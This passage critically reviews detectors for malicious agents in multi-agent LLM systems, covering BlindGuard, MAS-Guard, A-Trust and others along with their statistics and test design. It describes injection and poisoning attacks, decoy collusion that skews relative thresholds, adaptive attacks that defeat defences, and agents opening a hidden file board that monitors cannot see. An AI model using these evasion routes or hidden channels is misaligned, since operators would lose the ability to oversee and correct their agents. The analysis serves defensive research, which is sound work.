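Judging messages between agents is harder than judging chats, because harmless agent traffic is full of commands and data transfers. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a test of two small judges, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. The harmless half deliberately includes authorised data exports, discussions of security holes and quotations from attacks, so a filter that searches for suspicious phrases would raise many false alarms. Grok 4.7, a model from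 a different family, wrote the messages, so neither judge assessed its own writing.

However, the 1,000 messages come from 946 conversations, so almost every message is the only one from its conversation. Such a test can measure how well a judge recognises a hostile message, but it can hardly measure whether the judge detects an agent changing the others' minds over several rounds.

### Trust scores from attention

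In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) measure how a model processes a message instead of asking the model to judge it. They are a different team from the developers of SentinelAgent. Their method, A-Trust, scores six qualities drawn from the philosopher Paul Grice's work on cooperative conversation: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and quality of language.

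The training set contains more than 20,000 messages. Each bad message fails on exactly one of the six qualities, and other messages have no faults. Every message's context includes an agent's profile and a task in mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

Language models contain many attention heads, components that decide how much to draw on each token of the text so far. A head gives every token a weight, and its weights add up to 1. For a message $M$ of $n$ tokens, A-Trust takes the weights that the last token of the input gives to the message's tokens and computes their geometric mean:

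$$a^{l,h}(M) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^{l,h}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $i$. With two tokens and weights of 0.04 and 0.01, the result is 0.02. A-Trust then averages over the layers, which leaves one number per head position. Llama 3.1-8B, one of the models in the study, has 32 heads in each layer, so each message becomes a list of 32 numbers, $a(M)$. For each quality $r$, a logistic regression turns the list into the probability that the message violates it:

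$$P(\text{violation of } r) = \sigma(w_r \cdot a(M) + b_r)$$

The weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ come from training on 1,500 violations and 1,500 other messages, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The calculation is fast. The model that supplies the attention weights need not be one of the agents, so an operator can use A-Trust even when the agents' own attention weights are not accessible.

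Untrustworthy messages tended to receive more attention than harmless ones, and some head positions responded mainly to one kind of fault, such as position 2 to irrelevance and position 21 to lack of clarity. On messages outside the training set, A-Trust separated violations from other messages more clearly than did perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, or a GPT-4o judge that rated each quality. The judge's ratings sometimes hardly differed between the two groups.

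He and colleagues conclude that a model's attention can show signs of a fault that the model leaves out of its answers. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the ratings came from GPT-4o, whose attention weights are not public, and the attention weights came from a different model. A-Trust had also been trained on labelled examples from the same collection, whereas GPT-4o worked from a prompt.

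The scores may also reflect more than trustworthiness. The factual errors come from FEVER and the biased messages from StereoSet, two existing collections, while GPT-4o generated the messages for the other four faults. A classifier could score well partly by recognising a message's source. It could also pick up on length. Since a head's weights add up to 1, the geometric mean for a message of $n$ tokens cannot exceed $1/n$. This limit is 0.05 for 20 tokens and 0.005 for 200, so short messages will tend to get higher numbers whether or not they are true.

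In use, the system blocks a message if any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold. Let $t$ be the share of violations that a threshold catches and $b$ the share of sound messages that it lets through. He and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises

$$t + b - (1-b) - (1-t) = 2(t + b - 1)$$

Catching one more percentage point of violations therefore counts as much as letting through one more percentage point of sound messages, however rare violations are. If 100 in 100,000 messages are violations, a threshold that catches one more of them could wrongly block another 999 sound messages and still score the same. Wrongly flagged messages also accumulate across the six thresholds. If each threshold wrongly flags 5% of sound messages and their errors are independent, the system blocks 26% of them.

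The system also keeps a dated record of each agent's violations, so it can restrict an agent that repeatedly sends bad messages. The record uses the sender's identity but not the links. It could miss an agent that sends one important lie among many accurate messages, like the car in the example that omits one object.

### What the text cannot reveal

A filter that reads each message alone can miss a plausible falsehood such as "The park closes at noon on Tuesdays." The sentence contains no insult, threat or hidden command for a safety classifier to flag, and a judge can catch the error only if it knows the opening hours. This gap is serious because, in *NetSafe*, plausible falsehoods spread between agents while stereotypes and crude content hardly did. A filter for offensive text will therefore mostly block messages that other agents would have rejected anyway.

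Links help detect such falsehoods only if another agent has the correct information. In the earlier homework example, BlindGuard missed malicious agents that stayed on the subject and raised plausible doubts, even though it had the other agents' answers for comparison.

The other gap is requests that are acceptable from one agent but not from another. Suppose the sentence "Send the summary to this address" appears 100 times in a company's logs, 97 times from the coordinator for good reasons and three times from a compromised database agent. A filter that receives only this sentence must treat all 100 cases alike, so it either misses three attacks or blocks 97 legitimate requests. More training would not help, because the filter's input does not include the sender.

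*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Oracle, adds the missing information through written rules. For each message or tool call, it records the type of event, the sender, the receiver, the content and the context. The company that runs the agents writes a charter for each one that states its role, the message formats it accepts, the content it must not send or receive, and its permitted abilities. A separate configuration lists which agents may message which others and how to handle routes not on the list.

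In one example, an application looks up department statistics and emails a summary. A coordinator asks one agent to query the database and another to send the email. A database record contains a malicious instruction to send the summary to a stranger. If the database agent contacts the email service directly, MAS-Guard rejects the message because of its route, regardless of its content. But the instruction could also travel through the coordinator, using only permitted links. The route check would then pass it, and a language model would have to detect that the user never authorised the recipient.

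MAS-Guard can let an event through, give the agent feedback, ask the user for confirmation or block the event. If checks disagree, the strictest decision applies. It can also protect a system that includes another company's agent by checking the messages between that agent and the others. For agents whose internal steps it can observe, it adds language-model checks on user inputs, tool results and sensitive tool calls.

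Kachuee and colleagues tested it on six collections of tasks, four of them with several agents, using GPT-5.6-Terra, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Grok-4.3 as the agents. It reduced the overall attack success rate by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model. That figure combines the effects of the route checks and several text checks, so it doesn't isolate the value of the links.

Two features of the test make the result look somewhat better than it might in practice. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol write the charters and configurations using the documentation and sample tasks from each public collection, so the rules may fit those tasks better than rules for a new application would. They also count MAS-Guard as preserving usefulness if its score on harmless tasks is no lower than the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for unprotected agents. This allows some loss of performance, and more when there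 are few tasks.

A list of permitted routes uses the links between agents without a graph neural network. It is easy to inspect and needs no training data, but it treats every message on a permitted route the same way. A learned graph detector is useful only if it can find hostile messages on those routes that a good text filter would miss.

### Text and links in the same test

A strict message-only filter judges each message by itself. Some methods compare each agent's text with the texts of the whole group, without using the links. A graph detector can also compare it with the texts of the agent's neighbours. If a graph detector outperforms a strict message-only filter, the improvement could come entirely from seeing more text.

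In robot experiments by Mitchell and colleagues, cross-checking neighbours raised accuracy by almost 20 points against an attacker whose messages looked plausible individually. But those robots viewed the same scene, and the filter knew their positions. In most tests with language agents, the links reflect only the network shape the experimenter chose.

Miao and colleagues come closest to a comparison for language agents. In one experiment, they removed BlindGuard's trained network and scored each agent by the average similarity between its raw text embedding and everyone else's. This plain-text version still compares each agent with the group but ignores who is linked to whom. Both versions faced prompt injection and memory poisoning on CSQA, with GPT-4o-mini agents (all values in per cent):

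| Attack and shape | AUC, plain text | AUC, BlindGuard | ASR, plain text | ASR, BlindGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, chain | 67.56 | 80.00 | 28.33 | 23.67 |
| Prompt injection, tree | 67.56 | 74.67 | 29.67 | 24.00 |
| Prompt injection, star | 66.22 | 85.78 | 21.33 | 22.00 |
| Prompt injection, random | 77.78 | 75.11 | 33.67 | 30.00 |
| Memory poisoning, chain | 72.89 | 73.78 | 11.33 | 7.00 |
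| Memory poisoning, tree | 71.44 | 72.89 | 11.00 | 7.67 |
| Memory poisoning, star | 71.56 | 76.44 | 11.67 | 9.33 |
| Memory poisoning, random | 74.67 | 75.56 | 9.67 | 8.67 |

Averaged over the four network shapes, BlindGuard's AUC on prompt injection was 78.9%, compared with 69.8% for plain text. The difference was much smaller on memory poisoning, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Plain text had the higher AUC on prompt injection in the random graph and the lower attack success rate (ASR) in the star, although Miao and colleagues describe it as consistently inferior.

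The plain-text version also achieved about four fifths of BlindGuard's reduction in average ASR on both attacks. On prompt injection, the average ASR was 41.9% with no defence, 28.3% with plain text and 24.9% with BlindGuard. On memory poisoning, the figures were 24.8%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Cutting off any three agents would probably have achieved some of plain text's reduction.

Some of the differences in AUC are too small to mean much. If the scores come from three flags in each of 60 conversations, as they appear to, BlindGuard caught only about five more of the 180 memory-poisoning attackers per network shape, on average. The plain-text version ignores the links, but its scores on prompt injection still differed by more than 11 points between the star and the random graph. That variation must come from differences in the conversations or from chance.

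The larger gap on prompt injection is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the links, because BlindGuard adds a network trained on artificial anomalies and an average over the whole group as well as an average of the neighbours' embeddings. Miao and colleagues present the comparison as evidence for their training method, and that training could explain the entire gap.

Their other experiment, described earlier, removed BlindGuard's neighbour average and whole-group average on PoisonRAG. Detection got worse without the neighbour average, which is more direct evidence that the links help. However, removing it takes away other agents' text as well as the links, and averaging a few agents' texts can help even if those agents are chosen at random, because it gives the detector another estimate of the group's typical message.

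SAIGuard has a similar ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see how much it contributes. Shi and colleagues measure the result with the F1 score mentioned earlier, which they calculate from precision $P$, the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and recall $R$, the share of harmful messages that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On PoisonRAG, removing the graph simulation lowered precision from 98.36% to 95.24%, recall from 99.01% to 96.68% and F1 from 98.68% to 95.95%. The detector therefore missed about 3.3% of harmful messages, up from about 1%. Removing any of the other three components lowered F1 by less than one point.

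The simulation helps, but a version without it still found nearly all the harmful messages in this test. Shi and colleagues report the ablation for only one kind of attack and give no range over repeated runs. Removing the simulation also removes the layers that process the text as it moves through the graph, so the 2.73-point drop may not come from losing the links.

Reading the text more closely made a larger difference in XG-Guard. In the ablation described earlier, Pan and colleagues removed the token embeddings, leaving only one embedding per response. Averaged over the four shapes, the loss in AUC ranged from 4.6 points on PoisonRAG to 15.2 points on prompt injection with MMLU. The average over all six attacks was about nine points.

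The version without token embeddings kept its graph network, yet its AUC hardly changed from one graph shape to another, so its performance depended much more on the detail of the text than on the shape of the graph. Links could still be useful to some detectors, but a system with a graph network may be getting most of its results from text. The escape-room tests by Ma and colleagues also suggest this, since two standard methods that used a table of features did better than G-Safeguard.

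### Why a complete graph adds nothing

In a complete graph, an agent's neighbours are simply everyone else. If BlindGuard weights them equally, the neighbour average for agent $i$ in a group of $N$ is

$$h_i^{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j = \frac{N\bar{x} - x_i}{N-1}$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's own embedding and $\bar{x}$ is the average over the group. The network already receives both, so the neighbour average contains no new information. In the picnic example, agent 5 has the embedding (0, 1) and the group average is (0.4, 0.6). If all five agents were linked, the average of agent 5's neighbours would be

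$$\frac{5 \times (0.4,\ 0.6) - (0,\ 1)}{4} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

which is what averaging the other four embeddings gives.

The network could not use the neighbour average to compute anything new either. Its first layer multiplies the three lists by learned tables of weights, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$, and adds the results. Substituting the formula above gives

$$W_1 x_i + W_2 h_i^{\text{near}} + W_3 \bar{x} = \left(W_1 - \frac{W_2}{N-1}\right)x_i + \left(W_3 + \frac{N W_2}{N-1}\right)\bar{x}$$

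For a fixed group size, a network without the neighbour average could learn the two combined tables directly and produce the same output. Adding the average might still make training easier or harder.

A detector that measures each agent's distance from its neighbours fares no better, because

$$x_i - h_i^{\text{near}} = \frac{N}{N-1}(x_i - \bar{x})$$

In a group of eight where every agent is linked to all the others, each agent is 8/7 times as far from the average of its neighbours as from the average of the group, so ranking the agents by either distance gives the same order.

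More graph layers would not change this. They would allow more complicated comparisons of the texts, but in a complete graph every agent is linked to every other, so the table of links depends only on the number of agents and cannot help distinguish a malicious agent from a sound one. The exception is a system in which agents send different texts to different receivers, because a record of who received which text would contain information that one embedding per agent does not.

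### When links can help

In other shapes, the neighbour average does differ from the group average, but this can make detection either better or worse. Take a star of eight agents with three attackers. Suppose that all sound agents have the same embedding and that the attackers share another, a distance $D$ away. The table gives the distances for the outer agents:

| Hub | Compared with | Sound outer agent | Malicious outer agent |
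| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | its neighbour, the hub | 0 | $D$ |
| Sound | the whole group | $\frac{3}{8}D$ | $\frac{5}{8}D$ |
| Malicious | its neighbour, the hub | $D$ | 0 |
| Malicious | the whole group | $\frac{3}{8}D$ | $\frac{5}{8}D$ |

The links make the outer attackers much easier to recognise when the hub is sound, but they make the sound agents look malicious when the hub is an attacker. The whole-group comparison separates attackers from sound agents less clearly, but it rates the attackers as more suspicious in both cases. The links would therefore help a detector only if it had information about whether the hub is sound.

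Miao and colleagues say BlindGuard succeeds in the star network because a malicious hub clashes with the system as a whole, which makes it easy to recognise. That comparison requires only the text of the messages. The links become useful afterwards, when they show that cutting off the hub will protect the outer agents.

A short argument shows when links carry no information about who is malicious. Suppose that all agents answer the same question, none has yet read another's answer, and the experimenter has placed the attackers at random. Let $y$ be the list of which agents are malicious, $X$ their texts and $A$ the table of links. Since $A$ has no connection with either $y$ or $X$,

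$$P(y \mid X, A) = \frac{P(X \mid y)\,P(y)\,P(A)}{P(X)\,P(A)} = P(y \mid X)$$

If a detector already makes the best possible use of the texts, the links cannot improve its estimate. Real detectors use the texts imperfectly, so adding a neighbour average might still help them by chance or by making training more stable.

Detectors that run right after the agents' first answers, as Miao and colleagues intend BlindGuard to do, run when the majority of agents is most likely to still be sound. In a group where everyone answers the same question, however, this is also when the links add the least information. They become more informative once agents have read each other's messages. If an agent then changes its answer, for example, the links show whose messages could have persuaded it. INFA-GUARD uses the links this way to search for the source of an infection, but by then the attack has already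 begun to spread.

The argument does not apply to a team whose links follow its division of labour. In the picnic example, agents were linked because they worked on the same subject, so agent 5's bus timetables were suspicious in the food group. The argument also does not apply if attackers tend to occupy certain positions. For instance, an attacker may be more likely to reach an agent that reads outside email, and a detector could learn to check that position more closely.

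### Shuffling the links

Researchers could measure the value of the links by giving a detector the wrong ones. The test would keep every message and every label and change only the table that tells the detector who is linked to whom:

1. For each recorded conversation, randomly reassign the agents to positions in the graph, so that a chain remains a chain and a star remains a star.
2. Train the detector from scratch on the shuffled graphs.
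3. Test it on new conversations with links shuffled in the same way.
4. Repeat this with several random shuffles, and compare the results with those for the real links and for a version with no neighbour average at all.

Without retraining, a detector that learned from real links might do badly on shuffled ones simply because they are unfamiliar, which would make the links seem more useful than they are.

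If the detector does equally well with real and shuffled links, and worse without a neighbour average, it benefits from the extra text but not from knowing who is linked to whom. If it does better with real links than with shuffled ones, knowing the links helps. The gap between the real and shuffled results measures only what the links add to detection. The links would still have affected how the attack spread, because the agents used them during the recorded conversations.

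Reassigning agents to positions works better here than a common alternative, which rearranges the links but keeps each agent's number of links the same. In a star of eight agents, rearranging the links changes nothing, because only one arrangement gives the hub seven links and every other agent one. Reassigning the agents puts a different agent at the hub seven times out of eight. In a complete graph, neither method changes anything, as expected from the derivation above.

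The BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard papers do not report this control. Adding it would take little compute, because running the language models uses most of the compute in these experiments, and the control can reuse the recorded conversations.

The choice of task would matter as much as the shuffle. If eight agents all answered the same exam question, a test on their first answers would probably show little difference between real and shuffled links, and that result would not apply to a team that divides its work. A better test would give the agents separate jobs and link those that work together. In the picnic example, shuffling the links would clearly show their value. If the shuffle grouped agent 5 with agents 3 and 4 and left agents 1 and 2 as a pair, every agent's similarity to its neighbours would be 1, and the attacker would no longer stand out.

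## Evasion, unseen links and the limits of the tests

Even if the links help a detector, its published scores hold only under the conditions of the tests. In most tests so far, the attackers did not try to hide, the detector had a complete record of the links, and the researchers knew how many agents were malicious, none of which an operator can count on.

### Attackers that try to hide

Miao and colleagues tried two simple ways of hiding from BlindGuard, their own detector. In the first, the attackers colluded. One acted as a decoy and wrote something conspicuous, while its partners argued for a wrong answer in messages that resembled those of their neighbours. The table compares this with ordinary prompt injection on the same kind of questions, from CSQA (ASR after three rounds, in per cent):

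| Attack and shape | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, chain | 42.33 | 19.33 | 23.67 |
| Ordinary, star | 50.33 | 19.33 | 22.00 |
| Ordinary, random | 42.00 | 19.00 | 30.00 |
| Decoy, chain | 31.8 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| Decoy, star | 35.7 | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Decoy, random | 30.8 | 19.7 | 17.6 |

The decoy weakened the attack. Without a defence, the ASR in these three shapes was 10 to 15 points lower than for the ordinary attack, probably because off-topic text doesn't persuade other agents. BlindGuard also did better against the colluding attackers than against the ordinary ones, so the disguise seems to have failed.

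BlindGuard ended slightly ahead of G-Safeguard, but the gap in the random graph is only about six answers out of 300, if five sound agents each answered 60 questions, as the percentages suggest. After one round in that graph, G-Safeguard was ahead, at 18.3% to BlindGuard's 18.7% (lower is better). Miao and colleagues write that BlindGuard also had the higher AUC, but they give no AUC figures for this test.

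They also argue that supervised detectors give too much weight to conspicuous agents and are therefore misled by decoys. The results give this little support, because the decoy raised G-Safeguard's ASR by no more than 0.7 points in these three shapes and by about 2.7 points in the tree. Both detectors may have already lowered ASR as far as detection could. G-Safeguard found nearly all the ordinary attackers, with an AUC of at least 99%, but its ASR was still about 19%. The remaining wrong answers probably came from errors unrelated to the attack or from messages that spread before the first check.

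The test also gave the decoy little chance to work. BlindGuard always flagged three agents, and there were three attackers, so even if it flagged the decoy, it had two flags left for the decoy's two partners. With a limit of two flags, flagging the decoy would have let at least one partner escape. Miao and colleagues tested that limit only against ordinary attackers.

A decoy could do more harm to a system that sets its alarm threshold from the current conversation. Suppose the system flags every agent whose suspicion score is above the group's average. If five harmless agents score 1 and three attackers score 3, the average is 1.75 and the system flags all three attackers. If one attacker behaves oddly enough to score 20, the average rises to 3.875 and the system flags only that decoy. A threshold set in advance on harmless traffic, like SAIGuard's, would avoid this problem.

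In the second test, the attackers imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 76.00% in the tree to 83.56% in the star. It averaged 78.6% over the four shapes, almost the same as the 78.9% for ordinary prompt injection. The ASR after three rounds was 27.67% in the tree and about 21% in the other shapes.

These figures are hard to interpret because Miao and colleagues do not report an undefended run. In the random graph, the ASR with BlindGuard was 21.33% for the imitation attack, compared with 30.00% for the ordinary attack, although the AUC rose by less than three points. The attackers had been given the correct answer to imitate, and their messages may have passed some of the correct reasoning to the other agents. If so, the imitation made the attack less persuasive, and the low ASR is little evidence of how well the detector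 works.

In both tests, the researchers wrote a disguise and measured the result, whereas a determined attacker would keep adjusting its messages until the detector's score fell. The omniscient attacker in the robot experiments by Mitchell and colleagues learned in roughly this way, and it did much more damage than the attacker that only kept its messages within the normal range. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that BlindGuard may not withstand messages written to stay close to normal behaviour. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tailored attacks to eight defences for single agents and got past all of them.

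### Links the detector does not know about

A graph detector uses only the links listed in the system's configuration or recorded in a message log, so it misses any channel that appears in neither. The shared web in the study of false beliefs was one such channel, though the researchers had built it themselves. Agents could also open a channel that nobody planned.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents that are meant to work in isolation. The agents discover they can all read and write files in the same folder and start using it as a message board.

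The official graph would contain 1,000 nodes and no links. G-Safeguard would then have no senders' messages to pool, so it would score each agent only on its own text, without any sign that something was missing.

INFA-GUARD could do worse than a text filter, because it treats isolation as evidence of innocence. Zhou and colleagues smooth each agent's infection probability over time:

$$\bar{P}^{(t)} = 0.3\,P^{(t)} + 0.7\,\bar{P}^{(t-1)}$$

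Here $P^{(t)}$ is the network's latest estimate and $\bar{P}^{(t)}$ is the smoothed value. Under the rule described earlier, INFA-GUARD clears an apparently infected agent if its smoothed value has risen by less than 0.05 and no flagged agent is nearby. An agent with no path to an attacker counts as infinitely far away. Suppose such an agent has a smoothed value of 0.60 and a latest estimate of 0.75. The new smoothed value is 0.645, a rise of 0.045, so INFA-GUARD would dismiss the alarm. This would be a mistake if the agent had picked up the falsehood from a hidden board.

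Cutting links would not help either, since a flagged agent could keep posting to the board. The operator would have to find the board and close it. Once the operator has found the board, they can easily add it to the graph as its own node, as SentinelAgent does with shared memory. This takes at most 2,000 links, one for reading and one for writing per agent, compared with about a million to link every pair of agents in both directions.

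Finding the board requires records of what the agents do to files and networks, because the board does not appear in the log of official messages. If two agents with no connecting path start repeating the same unusual claim, their texts may offer a clue. But copies of one model working on similar tasks often write similar things, so this clue would also produce false alarms.

### Eight agents, three attackers and a quiz

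Most of the detectors in this field were tested with the same attacks and question sets, which Wang and colleagues first used for G-Safeguard. Miao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also reused the form of the agents' instructions. If those instructions give the attackers a recognisable tone, every detector tested on them can benefit from it, so good results in several papers would be weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

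The typical test has eight agents, three of them malicious. The agents answer quiz questions, so researchers can use an answer key to count wrong answers automatically. Wang and colleagues present one experiment, in which agents had different roles, as a real-world application, but it also used questions from CSQA and MMLU. Outside a quiz there is usually no answer key, and two good plans for a school picnic can differ in nearly every detail.

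The tests are also small. The percentages in the BlindGuard, XG-Guard and INFA-GUARD papers are mostly consistent with 300 answers from 60 conversations with five sound agents each. If those answers were independent, an ASR of 20% would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. But agents in the same conversation influence each other. If all five always gave the same answer, the sample would effectively be 60 answers, and the margin would be about 10 points. The true margin lies somewhere between. Testing two detectors on the same questions removes some of the noise from a comparison, but a lead of two or three points is still weak evidence that one is better.

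The fixed number of flags is a bigger problem. As mentioned earlier, Miao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues always flag three agents, exactly the number of attackers. Miao and colleagues chose a fixed quota because some methods would otherwise flag every agent and shut down all communication. The quota prevents that, but it also gives the detector a piece of information that no operator would have. Even a perfect ranking makes mistakes when the number of attackers changes:

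| Attackers among eight agents | Sound agents wrongly flagged, at best | Attackers missed, at best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 of 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 of 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 2 |

Only the third row, the one the tests use, allows a perfect result.

An operator would more likely flag every agent above some score. The threshold test by Miao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gave the following results on CSQA (ASR after three rounds, in per cent):

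| Attack and shape | No defence | Three flags | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, chain | 42.33 | 23.67 | 22.41 |
| Prompt injection, tree | 33.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| Prompt injection, star | 50.33 | 22.00 | 27.00 |
| Prompt injection, random | 42.00 | 30.00 | 29.31 |
| Memory poisoning, chain | 26.67 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Memory poisoning, tree | 21.33 | 7.67 | 6.67 |
| Memory poisoning, star | 27.00 | 9.33 | 15.67 |
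| Memory poisoning, random | 24.00 | 8.67 | 15.00 |

The threshold did better in three cases, equally well in two and worse in three. The gains were all under 1.3 points, while the losses were between 5 and 6.4 points. BlindGuard still prevented a good part of the spread without knowing the number of attackers, but its usual scores overstate its performance for some network shapes.

It is also unclear how an operator would set the threshold. Miao and colleagues give it as 0.5, which cannot refer to the score in their formula, the average similarity to all agents with the sign reversed. Suppose that three attackers have a similarity of 1 to each other and −1, the lowest possible value, to five sound agents. Each attacker's score is then

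$$-\frac{3 \times 1 + 5 \times (-1)}{8} = 0.25$$

They must therefore have rescaled the scores, but they do not explain how. If they stretched each conversation's scores to run from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring agent would always exceed the threshold, even in a group with no attacker. They report no false-alarm rate for this version, the figure an operator would need most.

### Four answers to the same question

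Four teams have measured how well G-Safeguard works against memory poisoning on PoisonRAG, with GPT-4o-mini agents in a random graph. The table gives the ASR after three rounds, by the detector that each paper introduces:

| Paper | No defence | G-Safeguard | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XG-Guard | 27.00% | 3.67% | 86% |
| BlindGuard | 24.67% | 7.00% | 72% |
| G-Safeguard | 14.62% | 11.11% | 24% |
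| INFA-GUARD | 38.3% | 18.0% | 53% |

The highest attack success rate with G-Safeguard, 18.0%, is almost five times the lowest, 3.67%. G-Safeguard's own developers report the smallest benefit, although rival developers might have more reason to make it look bad. The gap between 3.67% and 7.00% could be chance, since it amounts to about ten answers out of 300, but chance is less likely to explain the gap between 3.67% and 18.0%.

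The results without a defence vary even more in absolute terms, from 14.62% to 38.3%, so the four teams did not face quite the same attack. The groups of agents may have differed. The percentages that Wang and colleagues report for this case fit 171 answers, which is not a multiple of five, so their conversations probably did not have five sound agents each. Each team could also have drawn different links for its random graph. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers in the memory test were correct, and a different way of marking could change the ASR even if the agents wrote the same answers. The agents' model may have changed too. Pan and colleagues warn that companies can update a model without notice and keep the same name, which would make both the agents and the detector less predictable.

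BlindGuard's results also differ between the paper that introduced it and the XG-Guard paper, although the two papers share three researchers. In the same memory-poisoning test, its ASR was 6.67% in the first and 12.33% in the second. Its AUC was almost the same, at 82.67% and 81.78%, so it detected attackers about equally well both times. XG-Guard's ASR was 6.33%, which is six points lower than BlindGuard's in the same paper but only a third of a point lower than BlindGuard's original result. With memory poisoning on CSQA in the random graph, BlindGuard's ASR was 8.67% in one paper and 20.33% in the other, again with similar AUCs.

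The AUC is thus more reproducible than the ASR, at least between these two teams. That makes sense, because the ASR also depends on how persuasive the attackers are and how often honest agents make mistakes. Comparing detectors within one paper is safer than comparing figures from different papers.

All four teams found that G-Safeguard lowers the ASR in this test, but the size of the reduction differed between them. The INFA-GUARD experiments are the most useful check because a separate group ran them, though that group was promoting a competing detector. Ma and colleagues had no detector of their own to promote in MAADBench, their broad comparison, but they used agents' accidental errors instead of attacks. A shared benchmark with fixed conversations, hidden attacks and a varying number of attackers would settle much of the disagreement.

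None of the four papers reports using a detector in a system that people rely on. The first limitation Miao and colleagues list is that their work is restricted to simulated environments.

### When attacks are rare

In the standard test, 37.5% of the agents are malicious. A company whose agents handle invoices would hope for a far lower share, and this changes how many alarms are correct. Let $\pi$ be the share of malicious cases, $t$ the share of those that a detector catches, and $f$ the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags. Then

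$$\text{share of correct alarms} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Take an invented detector that catches 90% of malicious cases and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It checks 10,000 agent-rounds, where one agent-round is one agent's output in one round. If 1% are malicious, it catches 90 of the 100 malicious cases and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. The same detector looks very different at other rates:

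| Share malicious | True flags | False flags | Correct alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37.5% | 3,375 | 313 | 92% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The first row corresponds to the standard test. An operator who saw only that result would expect about one alarm in twelve to be false, but would then find that most alarms were false. If 1% of cases are malicious, the detector would have to flag fewer than about 0.9% of the sound cases for half its alarms to be correct. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, G-Safeguard flagged at least 20% of the sound cases.

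False alarms also build up within a conversation. Eight agents talking for three rounds produce 24 agent-rounds. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, about 71% of harmless conversations will contain at least one. A system that automatically isolates flagged agents would then interrupt most harmless conversations, causing the problems described earlier for teams whose members depend on one another.

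Flagging a fixed number of agents each round would be even worse. With eight agents per group, 10,000 agent-rounds take 1,250 rounds, and three flags per round make 3,750 flags. Only 100 of those agent-rounds are malicious, so at least 97% of the flags would be wrong, however well the detector ranked the agents.

Waiting for a second flag before acting could reduce false alarms. If errors in different rounds were independent, only 0.25% of honest agents would be flagged twice in a row, compared with 81% of persistent attackers. If 1% of all agents were malicious, about three quarters of those flagged twice would be malicious. But errors in successive rounds are unlikely to be independent. An honest transport specialist in a group that discusses food looks out of place in every round, so a second flag adds little evidence against it. Waiting also gives a real attacker another round to persuade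 the others.
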